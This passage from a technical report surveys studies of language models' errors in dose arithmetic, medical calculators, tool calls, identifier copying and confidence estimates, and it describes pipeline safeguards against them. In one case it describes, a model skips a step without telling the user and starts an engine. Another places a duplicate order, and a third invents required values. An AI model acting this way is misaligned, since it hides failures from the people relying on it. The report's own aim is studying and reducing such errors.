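| Unit | 186 mg becomes 186 mL | 4,464 mg, 24 times the dose |
| Strength | The bottle contains drops five times as concentrated as the syrup | 930 mg, 5 times the dose |
| Interval | Every 4 hours instead of every 6 | 1,116 mg a day instead of 744 mg |
| Daily limit | The total omits the paracetamol in a cold remedy | More than 744 mg a day |
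| Drug | The child gets a different medicine | 7.75 mL of the wrong drug |

The mistake in strength is realistic, because paracetamol drops can be five times as concentrated as syrup, according to *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*. The volume on the order is still 7.75 mL if the strength, interval, daily total or drug is wrong, so checking the volume alone would not reveal the error.

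### Tenfold and unit errors

Moving a decimal point by one place changes a dose tenfold but keeps its digits, so 1,860 mg looks as exact as 186 mg. People make this mistake too. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes 21 reports of medication errors in a neonatal intensive-care unit. Six involved a misplaced decimal point, and five of those led to ten times the intended infusion rate. In one case, someone set a pump to deliver norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, at 0.3 mL an hour instead of 0.03 mL. In another report, someone mixed up a dose in milligrams and a rate in millilitres per hour.

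Confusing two strengths of a drug can also cause an overdose. In resuscitation, a child needs 0.01 mg/kg of adrenaline, which is 0.01 mL/kg of a 1 mg/mL solution or 0.1 mL/kg of a 0.1 mg/mL solution. Giving the larger volume of the stronger solution supplies ten times the required dose, which can be fatal.

In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney failure. Claude recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day for a 10 kg toddler, as a continuous infusion. It converted this to 13–17 mg/kg per hour, ten times the correct figure of 1.3–1.7. The investigators' reading of the literature supported 800–1,200 mg a day. A program that used Claude's daily total would give the child at most half the right amount, while one that used the hourly rate would give at least 2.6 times the right amount. Claude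 had done earlier steps of the calculation correctly, and Hambrick and colleagues warn that the equations could convince someone who reads the answer quickly.

Models can also introduce unit errors when the input is correct. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) traced some of the remaining errors in one set-up to unit conversions the models invented for the values they received.

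### Calculations with all the facts

Model-written doses are most accurate when the question supplies every number. In the summer of 2024, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave 101 nurses and three language models nine calculations of children's doses (*Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, 2025). ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 (which the paper sometimes calls Claude 3.5) got all nine right, while the nurses averaged 93%. Llama 3 8B, a small model, got three wrong, each time giving too low a dose.

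One question was how many millilitres of the painkiller dipyrone to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg/kg, from a bottle with 1.25 g in every 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. Answering doesn't require knowing the usual dose of dipyrone or asking what else the child has taken.

Nine questions are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that gets 28% of such questions wrong would have about a 5% chance of answering all nine correctly. Llama failed three questions that 91–98% of the nurses got right, but it correctly answered the two that the nurses found hardest. A designer therefore can't rely on how hard people find a question to decide which answers need checking.

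The strongest models of late 2026 have done well on a much larger test. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models, without access to tools such as code, on calculations from radiation treatment and medical imaging. The answers are quantities such as radiation doses and machine settings, not drug doses, but most questions likewise supply every number needed. GPT-6 Astra answered all 300 of its questions correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered 99.3–99.7% of 600 questions correctly.

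These four models gave nine answers that were counted as wrong. Four followed a published standard on points that the questions had misstated or left open, so only five contained real errors. Three of those five were decimal slips that made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small. The overall rate of tenfold errors was one in 700 answers, but all three were among the 210 questions on calibrating a radiation beam, where the rate was one in 70. Even at the overall rate, a pipeline that wrote 7,000 doses a day would make about ten tenfold errors daily.

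A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 93.7% but made one mistake repeatedly. In 19 of 20 calculations of a treatment machine's output setting, it left out a correction for distance, which made the setting 3.0–6.5% too high. In five of these answers, it stated that no correction was necessary. With more reasoning, Sonnet still omitted the correction in 14 of the 20 calculations. Averaging several answers would do little to remove such a consistent error.

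*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) argues that medical calculator benchmarks largely test recall of formulas, which makes them a less direct guide to how well models do dose arithmetic.

Multiplying a stated dose per kilogram by a weight is also easier than knowing the correct dose per kilogram. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 cases of children's prescriptions, half with a wrong dose, frequency or drug. GPT-4o, which had a perfect score on the nurses' questions, found 22 of the 30 errors in the English version and raised false alarms on 6 of the 30 correct prescriptions. GPT-5 found 27 errors and raised 8 false alarms. Abu-Farha and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's perfect score does not extend to children's prescriptions in general.

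### Questions with missing facts

Real questions often leave out a fact that the answer depends on. For example, someone on Reddit asked whether they could take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough, but they didn't say when they had taken the first dose.

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, built a test called DoseBench from 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people labelled each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", using the limits on American product labels, and they agreed on 222 of the 230. Eight models answered every question five times, and the most common of the five answers counted. Consistency in this table is the average share of the five answers that matched the most common one:

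| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 82.9% |
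| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 80.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 85.1% |

Two of the models did no better than always answering "no", which would have scored 49.6%. Accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses.

None of these models was among the strongest of 2026. Kousar and colleagues also turned off reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, which may have lowered their scores.

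One failure shows why single-dose and daily limits need separate checks. A user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, and noted that this made 4,000 mg a day. GPT-4o-mini approved it because the daily total was within the usual maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. When another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, however, GPT-4o-mini cited the 1,000 mg limit and correctly answered "no". It gave its confidence as 9 out of 10 both times.

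A dosing schedule can easily follow a label's single-dose limit and interval but exceed its daily limit. The label of Extra Strength Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol, allows 1,000 mg every six hours but only 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Someone who took 1,000 mg every six hours all day would take 4,000 mg.

When Kousar and colleagues added a sheet of drug facts to the prompt, accuracy rose for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. But six models became worse at recognising ambiguous questions, and GPT-5.4-mini's score on these fell from 69.0% to 33.3%. A list of limits may make a question look answerable even though it can't supply missing details, such as when someone took their last tablet. Three models approved a larger share of prohibited doses with the sheet, and three approved a smaller share.

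A checklist made the models more cautious by reminding them to consider the strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. All eight identified more of the ambiguous questions and approved fewer prohibited doses. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but it correctly answered only about 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer. In a pipeline, that much caution would send many routine questions to a person or reject doses that the label allows.

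The models' answers were far more consistent than correct. For GPT-5.6-terra, 93.6% of answers matched the most common one, but that answer was right only 54.8% of the time. Rejecting an answer if a second attempt disagrees, as Kalai and colleagues tried, would therefore miss many of these errors. Stated confidence was also little help in spotting errors, since GPT-5.6-terra's averaged 9.2 out of 10 when the answer was right and 8.6 when it was wrong.

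Kousar and colleagues also tried a simple program that extracted the drug, amounts and times from each question and applied fixed rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of them right. Most of its failures came from extracting the times, so even software with the correct limits has to extract the right values from ordinary text.

### Doses that depend on the patient's condition

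Some doses also require a judgement about the patient. The safe maximum dose of a local anaesthetic depends on factors such as weight, age, pregnancy and kidney function, and too much can cause seizures or make the circulation collapse. In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, Suppan (2025) asked ChatGPT-4.0, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 1.0 for the maximum dose for ten invented patients, once each, in June 2024.

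ChatGPT gave doses above the safe maximum in nine of the ten cases. These doses were 198% too high on average, or about three times the limit. Copilot gave nine doses, and six were too high, by 217% on average. Gemini gave figures for only three patients, and two were too high. For one patient receiving a mixture of anaesthetics, the safe maximum was 6 mL of lidocaine, but ChatGPT and Copilot both gave 33.75 mL, a figure whose two decimal places suggest a careful calculation.

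Suppan set these limits using strict rules that cap the weight used in the calculation at 70 kg and reduce the dose by 20% for one risk factor, such as heart failure, or by 30% for two or more. Clinicians have no universally accepted standard, and many use weight alone. Under that looser rule, ChatGPT's overdoses fell to four in ten and Copilot's to three in nine. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which rule to apply, but even under the looser rule, both models overdosed far too often for unsupervised use.

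In intensive care, models must also handle many drugs at once. Chase, Most and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B on seven invented patients in autumn 2023. Each model wrote a full list of medicines for each patient, and seven specialist pharmacists reviewed every list. The pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of reviews of GPT-4's lists and 57.1% of reviews of Claude 2's, with the other two models in between.

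These percentages are shares of the pharmacists' reviews. GPT-4's 16.3% comes from eight reviews of lists for three patients, so some pharmacists accepted a list that others considered life-threatening. The pharmacists also found a median of 4.1–6.9 errors per list, depending on the model, but most were drugs without a clear purpose or choices that could have been better.

Some of the wrong doses were partly right. For a patient with raised pressure in the skull, one model recommended 250 mL of 23.4% saline, a very concentrated salt solution. The drug and strength were suitable, but the usual volume is 30 mL. GPT-3.5 recommended 1,250 mg of the antibiotic vancomycin for two patients whose cases Chase and colleagues considered similar, but as a single dose for one and every 12 hours for the other. Models also copied a norepinephrine rate of 0.09 micrograms per kilogram per minute from a patient's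 notes. Staff adjust this drug continually to reach a target blood pressure, so the exact rate applied only at the moment someone recorded it.

Hambrick and colleagues found that newer chatbots still gave unstable doses in July–September 2025. They entered the same question three times in separate sessions. For ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, the highest daily dose was on average almost six times the lowest. Even experts often give a range for such patients, but not one this wide. ChatGPT did not acknowledge any uncertainty in the 18 answers they examined. OpenEvidence, a service built on medical literature, varied least and agreed best with the investigators' reference doses, scoring 94% against 28% for Gemini. The much higher consistency in DoseBench may partly reflect its format, because five answers are more likely to match with only three options.

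A correct dose of the wrong drug can also be dangerous. *RxEval* (2026) describes cases where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked an allergy in the patient's record, or failed to recognise from laboratory results that poor kidney function required a different prescription. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often older models chose a safe medicine for a patient. Each question offered three medicines, one of which treated the illness but was unsafe for that patient. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, chose the safe medicine 59% of the time when the danger came from the patient's condition and 38% of the time when it came from another drug. On the drug-interaction questions, the other seven models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, probably because the unsafe medicine was otherwise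 a suitable treatment.

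## Having a lookup or a calculator supply the value

Language models are good at recognising that "82 kg" is a weight and "12 Mill Lane, Ashby" an address, but they are an unreliable source of coordinates, codes and doses. A pipeline can use the model only to interpret the text, and take the digits from a database, geocoder or calculator. Programs that a model can use in this way are called tools, and the values they receive are called arguments.

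For Ada Finch's home-visit order, the work could go like this:

1. The model copies the address, diagnosis, weight, dose per kilogram and patient number from the note.
2. A program checks that each copied passage occurs in the note.
3. The geocoder converts the address to coordinates and reports how well it matched.
4. A search of SNOMED CT returns a few concepts with names like "deep vein thrombosis". The model picks one by its label, and a program replaces the label with the code, 128053003.
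5. A calculator multiplies 1 mg/kg by 82 kg to get 82 mg.
6. A program writes the results into the record.

When a lookup or calculator supplies the value, every digit in the record comes from the note or from a tool. The model can still copy the wrong weight or pick the wrong diagnosis, and the tools can also have faults.

### MedCalc-Bench and its faulty calculators

The best evidence on having a tool supply the value comes from medical calculators, which turn facts about a patient into a number such as a measure of kidney function or a risk score. MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 test, covers 55 of them. Each question gives a patient note and asks for one result, so a model has to find the inputs, use the right formula and do the arithmetic. An answer calculated from an equation counts as right if it is within 5% of the reference answer, but a rule-based score must match exactly. On one public leaderboard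 for a corrected version of the test, the best models got only 34.8% right without help.

The reference answers were themselves unreliable. A March 2026 audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found and fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. One calculator gave patients no points for liver disease because a name in the code was misspelled. Another used 548.66 instead of 584.66 as the molecular weight of bilirubin. A third converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent amount of morphine with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, which made the result about 18 times too small.

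A bug in a calculator produces a wrong result for every patient it applies to, but a single test with a known answer can expose the bug, and correcting the code removes it permanently. A language model's errors are harder to find because they may affect only one answer in several hundred.

### Supplying the formula or the whole calculation

The simplest way to help is to put the formula in the prompt. The audit did this with two mid-range models, GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, and their scores rose from 51.9% to 81.5% and from 36.0% to 85.5%. Adding step-by-step instructions changed the scores by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Most of the failures therefore came from lacking the formula. Both models could run Python code, and GLM-4.6V may have used it for some of the arithmetic, which would explain its higher starting score.

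Zhong and colleagues also used programs instead of the model to do the arithmetic. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each of the 55 calculators and wrote a program to apply them. Their system ran each program on eight examples and sent any failures back to GPT-5.5, for up to four rounds of repair. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then only had to extract the inputs from each note.

| Method | Model | Right answers |
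|---|---|---|
| No formula | GLM-4.6V | 51.9% |
| Formula in the prompt | GLM-4.6V | 81.5% |
| Formula in the prompt | GLM-4.7 (275 questions) | 85.5% |
| One worked example in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | 62.73% |
| Extra training, no calculator | Qwen3-8B | 69.46% |
| Extra training and tested calculators | Qwen3-8B | 86.73% |
| Model writes its own Python code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.24% |

These results come from studies that used different models and sometimes different questions, so small differences between them mean little. The gain within Zhong and colleagues' experiment is clear. Qwen3-8B scored 83.73% with the calculators even without extra training, so the training explains only a small part of the improvement over 62.73%.

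The tests and repairs were important. When GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators without looking up the rules or repairing its code, they gave the right result only 74.45% of the time, even with correct inputs. With both steps, they were right 94.91% of the time.

### How the remaining errors move to the inputs

When a calculator does the arithmetic, the biggest remaining problem is extracting the right inputs. Extraction errors caused more than half of the wrong answers in Zhong and colleagues' test, even though their system got 97.47% of the individual inputs right. In the audit's tests without the formula, a common mistake was taking a value from the wrong hospital admission when a note described several. Checking that the value appears in the note doesn't catch this mistake.

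Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-Pro*, measured how accuracy falls as calculators need more inputs. Their benchmark has 2,268 cases and 77 calculators, and many of its questions describe a clinical goal without naming a calculator. These are the results for their own system, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b:

| Inputs needed | Extraction accuracy | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
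| 3 or fewer | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| 4–7 | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| More than 7 | 36.3% | 42.8% |

More results than extractions were correct, presumably because some wrong inputs don't change the outcome. For example, a scoring rule may give the same number of points for ages 66 and 68.

Zhao and colleagues counted 936 errors when the question named the calculator, and 929 of them were wrong values, units or categories. When the question gave only a goal, 883 of 1,120 errors came from failing to find the right calculators or choosing the wrong ones. A pipeline that always needs the same calculation should therefore specify the calculator in code instead of letting the model choose.

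Their system also checks the inputs before it runs a calculator. It looks for missing values, wrong types, disallowed categories and wrong units, then compares the values with the patient's record. If a check fails, the model extracts the inputs again. Removing these checks lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 64.5% on cases where one calculator's result feeds into another. The difference is seven cases out of 62, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

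Faulty calculators caused the remaining wrong answers in Zhong and colleagues' test. One question asked for the dexamethasone equivalent of 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, an implausibly exact dose. The extraction was right, but the program checked the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer word contains the shorter one, the program treated the drug as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.029 mg. The eight test examples had not exposed the fault. A designer should choose test cases that cover every drug, unit and branch in the code, because a random handful can miss one.

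### Whether strong models still need the calculator

The audit estimated how well a strong model could do with the formulas in the prompt. GPT-5.2-Thinking tried the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong and solved 140 of them. If it also solved everything that GLM-4.6V had solved, it would score 94.7%. Of the 58 questions it missed, 29 had faulty reference answers or ambiguous wording, and counting those as right gives 97.4%. But GPT-5.2-Thinking had search and other tools, so the estimate doesn't show that it could reach these scores without a calculator.

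Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well by writing its own Python code as the much smaller Qwen3-8B did with prepared calculators. Prepared calculators may therefore add little accuracy for a strong model that can run code, but they let a smaller model do about as well.

The strongest models of late 2026 often don't need a tool, but they still made occasional decimal errors in Nusrat's test of radiation calculations. A line of code that multiplies 1 by 82 doesn't make those errors, takes almost no compute, and gives the same answer after the next model update, so a calculator is worth having for doses even if the model rarely needs it.

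### When the model decides whether to use a tool

A calculator can't help if the model doesn't use it. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a database of patient records, a web search and a Python tool, all connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. The 118 tasks asked for something like a risk assessment without naming the calculators it required.

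The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose 66.7% of the right calculators and found 71.1% of the inputs, but only 33.9% of its results were correct. GPT-5 got 26.7% right and used Python an average of 0.06 times per task. Most models averaged less than one use per task. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.93, but it searched the web only 0.08 times per task, so it must have relied mostly on remembered formulas.

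Frequent tool use doesn't guarantee good results. Llama-3.1-70B used Python 3.41 times per task and got 1% of its results right. Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model to look up each calculator and run code for every calculation. Its share of correct results rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, still less than half of Claude's.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use tools more readily. But a pipeline doesn't have to rely on the model to call the tool. In the home-visit order, the program can run the calculator for every record.

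### Correct results that never reach the answer

A model may get the right result from a tool but still give a different answer. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, studied this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. They asked models 158 multiple-choice questions that required running PHREEQC. The program writes its results in a long report, and the models could also have it write selected values with more digits to a second file.

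The report was included in the model's prompt in one set-up, while in another the model received a table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open the report in 42–60% of attempts, and usually read the second file instead. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

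Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect by reusing simulations that GPT-5.2 had already run and changing only how it received the report. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report in the prompt and 61.8% with the table of contents. The models computed the correct value about as often in both set-ups but used it less often when they had to look for it.

Telling the models to round correctly didn't help, but after being told that the report was the authoritative source, they answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the right value.

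The extra digits also led to spurious precision. When GPT-5.4 had to write the number instead of choosing an option, it skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, and in 87 of those answers it gave more digits than the report did. A pipeline can avoid both problems by having a program copy the calculator's output into the record, so the model never retypes it.

### Calls that change on the way to the tool

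Software between the model and the tool can also alter a value. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands that AI coding agents had run on Windows computers. Each command passes through several programs before it reaches its target, and any of them may treat a quotation mark, a backslash or a line break as an instruction.

Of the commands from Anthropic's Claude Code that contained code, backslashes or long text, 12.0% changed before they arrived. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong command ran without an error message 80.7% of the time. On Linux, all of Claude Code's commands arrived unchanged, but some commands from other agents did not.

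Ordinary values can change too. In an experiment with one way of starting Windows PowerShell, 737 of a model's 1,165 calls changed, 662 of them at a value containing a space. An address such as "12 Mill Lane, Ashby" contains spaces, and a geocoder that received only "12" might still return a location.

Yang and colleagues built a repair that either delivers each command in a form the intermediate programs can't alter or doesn't run it. A pipeline designer can apply the same principle by passing values as structured data or in a file instead of pasting them into a command. Even with structured data, the tool itself may change a value. One tool for fetching web pages changed a backslash in a web address to a slash and reported success. It helps if a tool returns the arguments it received along with its result, so that the calling program can compare them with what it sent.

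### Arguments that nobody supplied

If Ada Finch's note left out her weight, the calculator would still need one. A model that filled the gap with a typical 70 kg would get back a dose of 70 mg. The multiplication would be correct, but the result would not show that the weight was invented. A tool's required arguments can lead a model to invent values, just as mandatory fields led GPT-5.5 to invent reactions in Usman's tests.

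Models sometimes handle a missing argument well. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test in which a user said "fill up my car" without giving an amount, and the small model Qwen3-8B asked how many litres. But when the fuel tool itself was missing, the model skipped the refuelling without telling the user and started the engine.

Another small model, xLAM-2-8b, tried to buy shares with an order tool that it didn't have. When the tool became available on the next turn, the model placed the order again, which created a duplicate. The program that runs the tools should reject and discard any call to a tool it hasn't offered the model, so that the call can't take effect later.

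Researchers disagree about which arguments count as made up. The checking prompt in *CAST* (2026) accepts only values that appear word for word in an allowed source and rules out common sense and typical defaults. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, also allows simple arithmetic, reasonable defaults and inferences that the user's words clearly support. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives its lowest score to agents that use guessed or placeholder values instead of asking.

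The strict rule is easier to enforce, because a program can search the source for the exact text. It works best if the tool's arguments are values that the source states. If a tool takes the finished dose as its argument, the strict rule would reject 82 mg, which isn't in the note, while the looser one would accept it as arithmetic. If the tool instead takes the weight and the dose per kilogram, both "82 kg" and "1 mg/kg" pass the strict rule, and code calculates the dose. The tool should also accept the unit as written, so that code rather than the model converts pounds to kilograms.

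When a required argument is missing, the calculator should return an error, and the pipeline should ask the hospital for the weight.

### How well models copy identifiers

Many tools need an identifier as an argument, and a model can also make a mistake when copying it. Software often uses UUIDs, which are strings of 32 letters and digits in five groups, usually generated at random. A user reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, that GPT-4.1-mini changed 8dbe6430-8164-473a-abf5-333181908ab1 so that it ended in "abf5" instead of "ab1".

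Controlled tests suggest why this happens. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copied random strings of letters almost perfectly but often failed on strings with long runs of the same letter, either stopping too early or continuing too long. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Accuracy fell as strings got longer and more repetitive, often to well below 50%. The models also made mistakes when converting lists of 200–500 repetitive measurements into Python's list format.

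Wen and colleagues propose that models copy partly by position and partly by matching. In matching, the model finds where the last few characters it wrote appear in the original and continues with whatever comes next there. This works well in a random string, where a short stretch of characters rarely occurs twice, but in a repetitive string it can lead to the wrong place. The forum user's example fits this explanation. The characters "ab" occur twice in the UUID, followed by "f5" the first time and "1" the second, and after the second "ab" the model continued with "f5". But one example is weak evidence, and the controlled tests mostly used strings of hundreds or thousands of characters, much longer than a UUID.

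Two similar identifiers in the same prompt could cause the same confusion, leading a model to write one valid identifier in place of the other. The blog tianpan.co describes an agent that refunded account acct_7H9j2 instead of acct_7H9j3, but gives no source for the incident. It attributes the error to models being bad at copying random strings, but Guo and colleagues' results contradict that explanation. If such swaps happen, a more likely cause is that the two account numbers begin with the same characters.

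The most direct test of identifiers is in Hale's *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, published by Boundary, which makes software for AI developers. Claude Haiku had to group 200 items under 100 identifiers. With UUIDs, it made 29 errors in one run and 68 in another. When a program replaced the UUIDs with small whole numbers, it made 5 and 6 errors. The stronger Claude Opus 4 was 80% accurate with UUIDs and 100% accurate with the small numbers.

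These counts include missing identifiers and wrong totals as well as copying mistakes. With half as many items and identifiers, Haiku made only two to four errors either way. So a seven-digit patient number that appears once in a short note should be fairly safe to copy, but a batch of 100 UUIDs is not.

### Short labels and references

The remedy in Hale's test is simple to build. Before each request, a program replaces every identifier with a short label and keeps a table matching labels to identifiers. The model receives and writes only the labels, and the program converts them back to identifiers. This also saves money, because a UUID took 24 tokens with OpenAI's tokeniser and a number below 1,000 took one.

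Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly recommends that tools return names and other meaningful text in place of technical identifiers. Anthropic reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers counted from zero, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks, but it gives no figures. It also recommends clear names for arguments, such as "user_id" instead of "user". If a later step needs the real identifier, the tool can offer a detailed version of its reply that includes it.

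If the labels run from 1 to 100, a miscopied label within that range will match another real record. Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) describes labels made of six random letters and digits. These allow about two billion combinations, so a miscopied label will almost certainly match nothing, and the program can reject it. Dexter notes that plain numbers may work well if the prompt doesn't contain much other numerical data. In a medical note full of weights and doses, letters are less likely to cause confusion.

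tianpan.co suggests building this into the tool itself, so that it accepts only a reference to a record from an earlier search. The program then looks up the identifier, and a model that invents a reference gets an error. If a conversation lasts several turns, the table has to last as long, or "B" might mean one patient in the first turn and another in the second.

For the home-visit order, a program could find every seven-digit string in the note and label each with a letter. The model would choose the letter for the patient number, and the program would copy that number into the record with its leading zero intact.

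Labels prevent copying errors, but a model can still pick the label for type 1 diabetes when the note describes type 2. Each label should therefore appear next to the record's name and enough detail to tell the record apart from the others.

### Keeping the geocoder's match quality

Along with coordinates, Google's geocoder returns the address it matched and a label for the kind of match. "ROOFTOP" means a precise address, "RANGE_INTERPOLATED" a position estimated between two known points on a road, "GEOMETRIC_CENTER" the middle of something like a street or a district, and "APPROXIMATE" anything looser. If a geocoder can't find 12 Mill Lane, Ashby, it may return the centre of Ashby, which could be kilometres from the house. Those coordinates would have as many decimals as the coordinates of the house itself.

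The label can be lost at several points. The code that calls the geocoder may pass on only the latitude and longitude. If the label reaches the model, the model may leave it out, as o3 did in Mioduski's study. This is more likely when the output schema has no field for the label. Even if the record includes the label, the next program's database may have columns only for the coordinates.

A program should therefore copy the label and the matched address straight from the geocoder's reply into the record, and every later program should keep them with the coordinates. The status should be "found" only if the geocoder matched a building, not just "Ashby", and the matched address agrees with the one in the note.

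A weak label is more informative than a strong one. With a tolerance of 50 m, an "APPROXIMATE" label is enough reason to keep a point out of the nurse's route planner. Padilla's results in Puerto Rico showed that a point labelled "ROOFTOP" still needs checking before it is accepted.

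## Obtaining an uncertainty estimate that matches the error rate

A geocoder's "APPROXIMATE" label means that a point may be far from the house, but it doesn't give a distance that a pipeline can compare with its tolerance. Language models will give a numerical estimate of their error on request, but without correction they are usually too confident. Correcting their estimates against cases with known answers works well for measurements, as long as new cases resemble the known ones. For identifiers, this correction gives a realistic probability that a code is right, but it can't separate right codes from wrong ones if the model's confidence is about the same for both.

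### A range, a radius or a probability

The uncertainty estimate for a dose is a range, such as 78–86 mg, and for a coordinate it is a radius around the point. Both need a stated coverage, because a 40 m radius that contains the true position 50% of the time is very different from one that contains it 99% of the time.

A range isn't useful for an identifier, so the only sensible uncertainty estimate is the probability that the identifier is right. A measurement can also have a probability once someone has set a tolerance. For example, there might be a 95% chance that a pair of coordinates is within 50 m of the house it is meant to locate.

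A program can get an uncertainty estimate by asking the model for one, by reading its token probabilities, or by comparing several answers.

### Asking for a probability

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right.

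One of the six sets, LifeEval, resembles a tolerance check. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, as people tend to be. If the same pattern holds for coordinates, a model will overstate its chance of being within 50 m and may understate its chance of being within 50 km.

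On LifeEval, the five reasoning models did much better than the other six. Their average confidence was 53.5%, against a true figure of 54.2%, while the others averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. Models also round their estimates, and 91.4% of the probabilities stated by the non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%. Moving a pipeline's cut-off from 95% to 96% could therefore reject a large share of its values.

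A model's stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense gave six open-weight models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16–27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

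A pipeline can use this finding by sending each value back in a new request, as if a user had written it. This improved calibration in the experiment, but the researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. In a pipeline where most values are right, the same method could make the model too cautious.

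*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that these problems are unsurprising, because a model's stated confidence is just more generated text. Models learn from their training text how people express confidence, not how often their own answers are right.

### Asking for a range

For measurements, the program can prompt the model for a lower and an upper limit instead of a probability. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested such ranges in *LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025) using FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten. For example, the answer to how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania is 13, meaning 10¹³.

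Across several small commercial models, 99% confidence ranges contained the true answer 65% of the time. Requesting a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Coverage alone is a poor target, because a range from zero to infinity always contains the answer. FermiEval therefore uses the Winkler score, which also penalises width:

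score = (U − L) + (2/α) × d

Here L and U are the limits of the range, and α is the share of misses allowed, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. The distance from the true value to the nearer limit is d, which is zero if the value lies inside the range. Lower scores are better. For the pennies, a range of 11–14 scores 3. A narrower range of 10–12 misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22 as a 90% range and 202 as a 99% range.

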